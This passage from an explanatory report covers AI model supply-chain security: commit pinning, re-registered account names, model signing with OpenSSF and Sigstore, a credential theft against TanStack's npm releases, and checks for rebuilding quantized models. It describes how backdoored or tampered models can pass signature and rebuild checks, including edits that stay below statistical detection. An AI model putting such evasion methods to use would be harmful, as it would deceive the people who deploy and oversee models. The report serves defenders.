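| An attacker has re-registered the name | Attacker's files | Error |

In the last situation, the attacker's repository has its own history, and no commit in it has the hash that the first clinic requests. The attacker has no practical way to create a commit with that hash but different files. If the attacker uploaded a copy of DentalAI's original repository with its full history, the request would succeed but return the version the programmer tested. According to Legit Security, Hugging Face advises users to pin a revision so that the download fails after a takeover.

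The programmer has to identify the model version by its commit hash. Hugging Face requires the full-length hash, not the seven-character short form. Its software also accepts a branch name, such as "main", but a branch changes with each new version, and an attacker can create one with the same name.

A pin guarantees only that the version stays the same. If the programmer chose the version after the takeover, or if DentalAI's own model had a backdoor from the start, the software will fetch the bad version every time. The pin also relies on the hub to return the right files for a commit, so it gives less protection against an intruder who controls the hub itself.

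Some models also load code from a second repository. Pinning the model doesn't fix the version of that code, and if the second repository's owner has deleted their account, an attacker can re-register the account name. Transformers has a separate setting for pinning the code, but programmers have to know to use it. Leaving trust_remote_code off avoids the problem for models that don't need custom code.

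Pinning also delays updates. If DentalAI discovers that toothfAIry overlooks a certain type of cavity and publishes a correction, the first clinic will keep using the faulty version until someone tests the new one and changes the hash. The second clinic gets the correction immediately, but it would get an attacker's files the same way.

Few developers seem to check what they load. Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026), in *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, looked for recurring patterns in how public code uses models that a security database had flagged as unsafe. They studied 1,156 Python files from 817 repositories and found no evidence in any of the patterns that the code verified a model's provenance. People who use flagged models may be less careful than others, so the result may not apply to all developers. But it suggests that a defence each programmer has to switch on will leave many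 programs unprotected.

### Private copies and searches for abandoned names

For sensitive systems, Unit 42 recommends scanning and verifying the model, copying it to storage the organisation controls, and loading it only from there. If someone takes over the model's name, loading a pinned version produces an error, which protects the clinic but may stop its product from working. With a private copy, the product keeps running even if DentalAI deletes everything. Copying doesn't fix a model that was already bad, though, and the clinic has to pay for storage and check for updates itself.

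Organisations can also search their existing code for abandoned names, and Unit 42 advises including comments and default settings. If a name returns a 404 error because the author's account no longer exists, an attacker may be able to register it. A redirect is harder to notice because the program still works, so the search also has to check whether the old author's account exists. Legit Security recommends replacing every redirected name with the current one. The program is then unaffected if someone else registers the old name.

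The search has to happen before a takeover. Once an attacker has registered DentalAI and uploaded a model named toothfAIry, the account exists and the address returns neither an error nor a redirect. A search can then detect the change only by comparing the model with an older record, such as a commit hash the clinic saved or the identity of whoever used to sign the files.

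## Model signing and what it can prove

Pinning a commit hash lets a clinic recognise a model version it has already tested, but it doesn't help the clinic check who released the next one. Model signing can help with this, because a developer can sign every version under the same identity. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) announced the first stable release of a signing tool in April 2025. Engineers from Google, NVIDIA and HiddenLayer developed it within the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group. The tool works with any model format.

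### From file hashes to a signature

Suppose the insurer's model consists of a weights file, a configuration file and a tokenizer, which splits text into the units the model reads. The developer's copy of the tool computes a hash of each file and lists the hashes in a manifest. It then signs the manifest and saves the result as a separate file, so the model's files don't change. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) presents this layout as a standard format that other tools can adopt.

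The insurer's copy of the tool checks the signature on the manifest, hashes the downloaded files and compares the hashes with those in the manifest. Under the guidance in CoSAI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), the signature is valid only if every file matches. If someone has altered a file and edited the manifest to match, the signature check will fail.

In *Sentry*, Gan and Ghodsi (2025) report that GPT2-XL, which is small by current standards at 1.6 billion weights, takes up to 26 seconds to hash. Their system hashes models on the graphics card, up to 269 times as fast as their baseline on an ordinary processor. Speed matters because CoSAI recommends checking a model after downloading it and again just before loading it, in case somebody alters the files on disk in between.

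CoSAI also wants developers to sign as early as possible, since an insider could tamper with a model between training and publication. A signature can't reveal tampering that happened before signing. Google (2025) argues for signing on the assumption that nobody has compromised the training systems.

### Files outside the manifest

A signature covers only the files in the manifest. If a developer signs the weights alone, the signature stays valid even if an attacker changes the configuration file or the chat template, which arranges the user's message and the developer's instructions into the text the model reads. Arif, Lou and Zheng (2026) argue in *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* that such text files get less protection than weights, although they directly influence how a finished application behaves.

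Developers can close this gap by using the OpenSSF tool to sign a whole folder. An attacker might still add a file that the manifest doesn't list. CoSAI suggests hubs could reject models with unlisted files, and IBM's *Signature verification* tells users that, before checking their copy, they should make sure nobody has added, removed or changed anything in it.

### Signing with a key or with a login

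A developer can sign a model with its own secret key and publish the matching public key. It can also get a certificate, a signed statement from an authority that the key belongs to a named party, so that users who trust the authority don't have to collect each developer's key separately. Either way, the developer has to keep the secret key safe for as long as it is in use, because anyone who copies it can sign as the developer.

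Google recommends a different method as the default, a service called Sigstore that doesn't need long-lived keys. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* explains how it works. The developer logs in through an existing account, such as a company email account, and the login provider confirms their identity. Sigstore then issues them a certificate that lasts just long enough to sign one model. The signature and certificate go into a public log, so users can still verify the model after the certificate expires by checking its entry.

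An insider who can log in under the company's identity will get a valid signature. The log makes the signing public, but the company will notice only if somebody compares the log with the list of models it meant to release. Sigstore's further claim that monitoring the log stops a rogue insider from passing off new models as the company's own therefore goes too far.

### Whose signature to expect

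An impostor can validly sign its own files. If Open-OSS had signed its copy of OpenAI's Privacy Filter, every hash would have matched and the signature would have been genuine, because Open-OSS did approve those files. A user could have detected the fraud only by comparing the signer with the expected one, whose identity they would have had to learn from another source.

Users of the OpenSSF tool enter the expected identity and login provider when they verify a Sigstore signature. IBM publishes both for its Granite models on its own website, where an impostor with a hub account can't change them. If users took the identity from the model card instead, an impostor could put their own identity there.

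Signing tools generally leave this problem to the user. In *Best practices for signature verifcation*, Josefsson (2026) compares newer tools with PGP, an older system for signing and encrypting data. Getting public keys to the people who need them has always been difficult with PGP, but Josefsson thinks the newer tools are worse at this because they have "given up on solving it". CoSAI likewise tells users to decide which identities they trust before checking a signature. It also claims that if a company signs everything it releases, another company can't pass off a model as coming from it, but this is true only for users who know that the first company signs its models and which identity it uses.

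The table shows what a user sees in four kinds of attack if the attacker signs the malicious files.

| Attack | User knows the expected signer | User accepts any valid signature |
|---|---|---|
| Look-alike publisher | Wrong signer | Valid signature |
| Stolen hub account | Wrong signer, unless the hub account is also the signing identity | Valid signature |
| Re-registered name | Wrong signer, unless the attacker can also get the old signing identity | Valid signature |
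| Stolen signing identity | Valid signature | Valid signature |

A thief with a stolen access token can replace a model's files, but can't sign as the developer if signing requires a separate key or login. If the thief leaves the old signature in place, its hashes won't match the new files. Deleting the signature works better against users who treat signatures as optional. The thief could also restore an older version with a known fault. Its original signature would still be valid, since a signature doesn't show which version is newest.

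Signing through the hub account removes this protection. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes a prototype on Kaggle that automatically signs each model during upload, using the uploader's hub identity. This spares developers extra work, but a thief who uploads through a stolen account gets a signature in the developer's name.

If DentalAI deletes its account and an attacker registers the name, the attacker can't sign with DentalAI's old key, so a clinic that had recorded who signed an earlier version of toothfAIry would notice the new signer. But a signing identity can also pass to someone else. Suppose DentalAI signed through Sigstore with an email address and then let its web domain lapse, as the developer of Kokoro did. The domain's next owner might be able to receive email at that address and log in under the same identity. After a legitimate sale, Dentalligence's first new version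 of toothfAIry would have an unfamiliar signer, and the clinic would have to find out whether to trust it.

Knowing the expected signer doesn't help if an attacker has stolen the signing identity. An attacker with a copied key can sign in private, and the developer may not find out until a malicious file turns up. With Sigstore, the attacker needs access to the developer's login at the time of signing and leaves an entry in the public log.

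### Valid attestations on malicious packages

In May 2026, an attacker stole a signing identity from TanStack, a project that publishes software packages for web developers. According to GitLab's *CVE-2026-45321* (2026), 84 malicious versions of 42 packages appeared on npm, a public package registry, within about six minutes. These versions contained malware that stole passwords and other credentials. The attack then spread to more than 170 packages, including some published under the name of the AI company Mistral.

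The malicious TanStack packages had valid attestations. *Mini Shai-Hulud* (2026) explains why. It comes from the project that maintains SLSA, a framework for grading how well software developers protect their build process. The attacker ran code inside TanStack's automated release process and stole the token the process used to identify itself. The attestations correctly named TanStack's repository and release process, so a user who checked for both would have accepted the packages.

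According to SLSA, npm's attestations reach only its Build Level 2, although several reports said that the packages met Level 3. Level 3 requires the build platform to stop builds from influencing one another or accessing the signing credentials, which would have prevented this attack. But Level 3 wouldn't protect against a developer who approves malicious source code.

SLSA also points out that both release runs behind the malicious packages had failed. An alert for packages published from failed runs could have revealed the attack within minutes. Another defence is for independent parties to build the same source code on their own machines and compare the results. This is impractical for LLM training, which is very expensive and rarely gives identical weights twice, but quantizing a model is far cheaper to repeat.

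### Rebuilding quantized models

*What You Sign Is Not What You Run* tested whether outsiders could rebuild popular quantized models from published information. In August 2026, the researchers took the 200 most downloaded Hugging Face repositories with GGUF models and excluded two that contained no weights. For one file from each of the remaining 198, they looked for the original weights, the version of the conversion program, any calibration data and the build environment. Calibration data shows which weights matter most and guides how they are rounded. The build environment includes the compiler and processor settings used to build the conversion program. None of the repositories provided all of this information.

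GGUF has no field for the build environment, so no file could have passed on the basis of its metadata alone. The researchers therefore also searched the model cards. Nineteen listed the version of the conversion program, but none listed the compiler, the processor type or the relevant rounding setting. In 148 of the 198 cases, the original weights and any calibration data were available, and only the record of the version and environment was missing.

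The environment matters because a computer can calculate a × b + c in two ways. It can round the product and then round the sum, or it can round only once, after the addition, and the results may differ slightly. The conversion program uses such calculations to choose a scale for each block of weights, and a tiny difference can change the choice. Two conversions of the same model can therefore produce different files even if nobody tampered with either.

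The researchers then tried to rebuild eight files, two from each of four repositories by the same publisher. Using only what the model cards disclosed, they reproduced one. After supplying the rounding setting and the precision of each group of weights, they reproduced seven on x86 processors and five on arm64. The file they couldn't reproduce on x86 came from an older version of the program and matched none of the six builds they tried. Quantized models can thus be verifiable in principle, though a trial with one publisher can't show how many are.

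A model's developer signs the original weights, and a third party signs the quantized file, which has a different hash. Neither signature shows that one file came from the other, and a dishonest converter can put a valid signature on a backdoored file. To establish the link, someone has to repeat the conversion and get the same file. Researchers have proposed that converters sign a list of all their inputs and settings. Independent rebuilders would then repeat the conversion and publish the results in a public log, so that ordinary users wouldn't have to repeat it themselves.

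This works best if every honest conversion gives the same result. Switching off the combined calculation made all four types of quantized file that the researchers compared match across two platforms. In their quality test, it worsened the model's score for predicting text by 0.06%, within the margin of error.

Accepting a close match instead of an exact one could let an attacker alter the model undetected. The researchers estimate that small changes to almost 0.2% of the weights, about two million in the model they tested, could pass as ordinary rounding differences. They also made a model complete "the opposite of hot is" with "hot", using edits too small for their statistical checks to detect.

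Checking a random sample of the file is not much better. If an attacker has altered m of a file's N blocks and a rebuilder checks k of them at random, the chance of finding an altered block is at most km/N. With ten altered blocks in a million, checking 1,000 blocks gives a chance of no more than 1%. Even an exact match of the whole file shows only that nobody tampered with the conversion, which could still preserve a backdoor in the original weights.

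### Richer attestations and bills of materials

Supporters of signing see it as a foundation for better evidence, and CoSAI sets out three stages. In the first, a developer signs the model as a single package. In the second, everyone who fine-tunes or converts the model signs their own version and links it to the one they started from. In the third, developers also sign attestations about details such as training data and test results, and users' systems automatically accept or reject models based on them. The insurer could then block any model whose converter is not on an approved list.

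These attestations can be false. CoSAI argues that a signature ties each claim to its author, so users can stop trusting anyone who turns out to have lied. This gives an established company a strong reason to be honest, but an impostor can discard one identity and create another. Someone also has to discover the lie first. CoSAI also acknowledges that a later developer can't trace a model's full history if an earlier one signed only the files.

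Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos (2026), in *Attesting LLM Pipelines*, propose a gate that checks each model before a company uses it. The gate examines signatures, attestations, file formats and scan results, then allows, blocks or quarantines the model. A model with too little evidence goes into quarantine until someone reviews it. The researchers have planned tests but don't yet report results, and they accept that the gate can't reliably detect subtle backdoors.

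Their design includes a bill of materials, a machine-readable list of a model's components and origins, such as its parent model, datasets and software. Such a list is most useful after an incident. If someone finds a backdoor in a widely used model, the insurer can search its bills of materials for assistants based on that model. Like any attestation, a signed list may still be wrong or incomplete. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* also found that none of the specifications it examined, including one for bills of materials, requires all the details needed to rebuild a quantized model.

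Few companies have time to check every attestation for every component. SLSA describes a shortcut in which a trusted verifier checks them all and signs a summary. This saves the insurer work, but the insurer then has to know who the verifier is and rely on it.

### Adoption by publishers and hubs

NVIDIA has signed all of its own models in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, according to NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. Users check the signatures with a certificate they download from NVIDIA. The company illustrates its "Signed" badge with a page for Llama 3.1, which Meta developed. A valid signature shows that the copy came from NVIDIA, but users still have to trust NVIDIA to have obtained the right files from Meta.

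Some publishers on Hugging Face sign models themselves. Cohere's *Securing AI supply chains* (2025) announced signatures for all the company's Command models there. IBM also signs models but still calls the feature experimental.

Hugging Face supports a different kind of signature. Its *Signing commits with GPG* explains how publishers can sign each commit with GPG and upload the public key to their account. The hub then marks the commit "Verified". Because the hub gets the key from the account, someone who took over the whole account could probably add their own key and get the same mark.

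Since June 2026, publishers have also been able to upload models from an automated release process without a stored access token, according to Hugging Face's *Publish models from CI without HF_TOKEN* (2026). This removes a secret that could be stolen, but it doesn't give users a signature to check. It also follows the npm arrangement that the TanStack attacker abused, so publishers still have to protect the release process. Hugging Face's *Changelog* (2026) mentions no support for OpenSSF signatures in its entries from late May to the end of June, though the hub could have added it at another time.

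No published study appears to have measured what share of models are signed, or how many users check the signatures. The announcements from NVIDIA and Cohere cover only their own models, while Hugging Face hosts more than three million public model repositories. A missing signature is therefore a useful warning only if the user knows the publisher normally signs its models.
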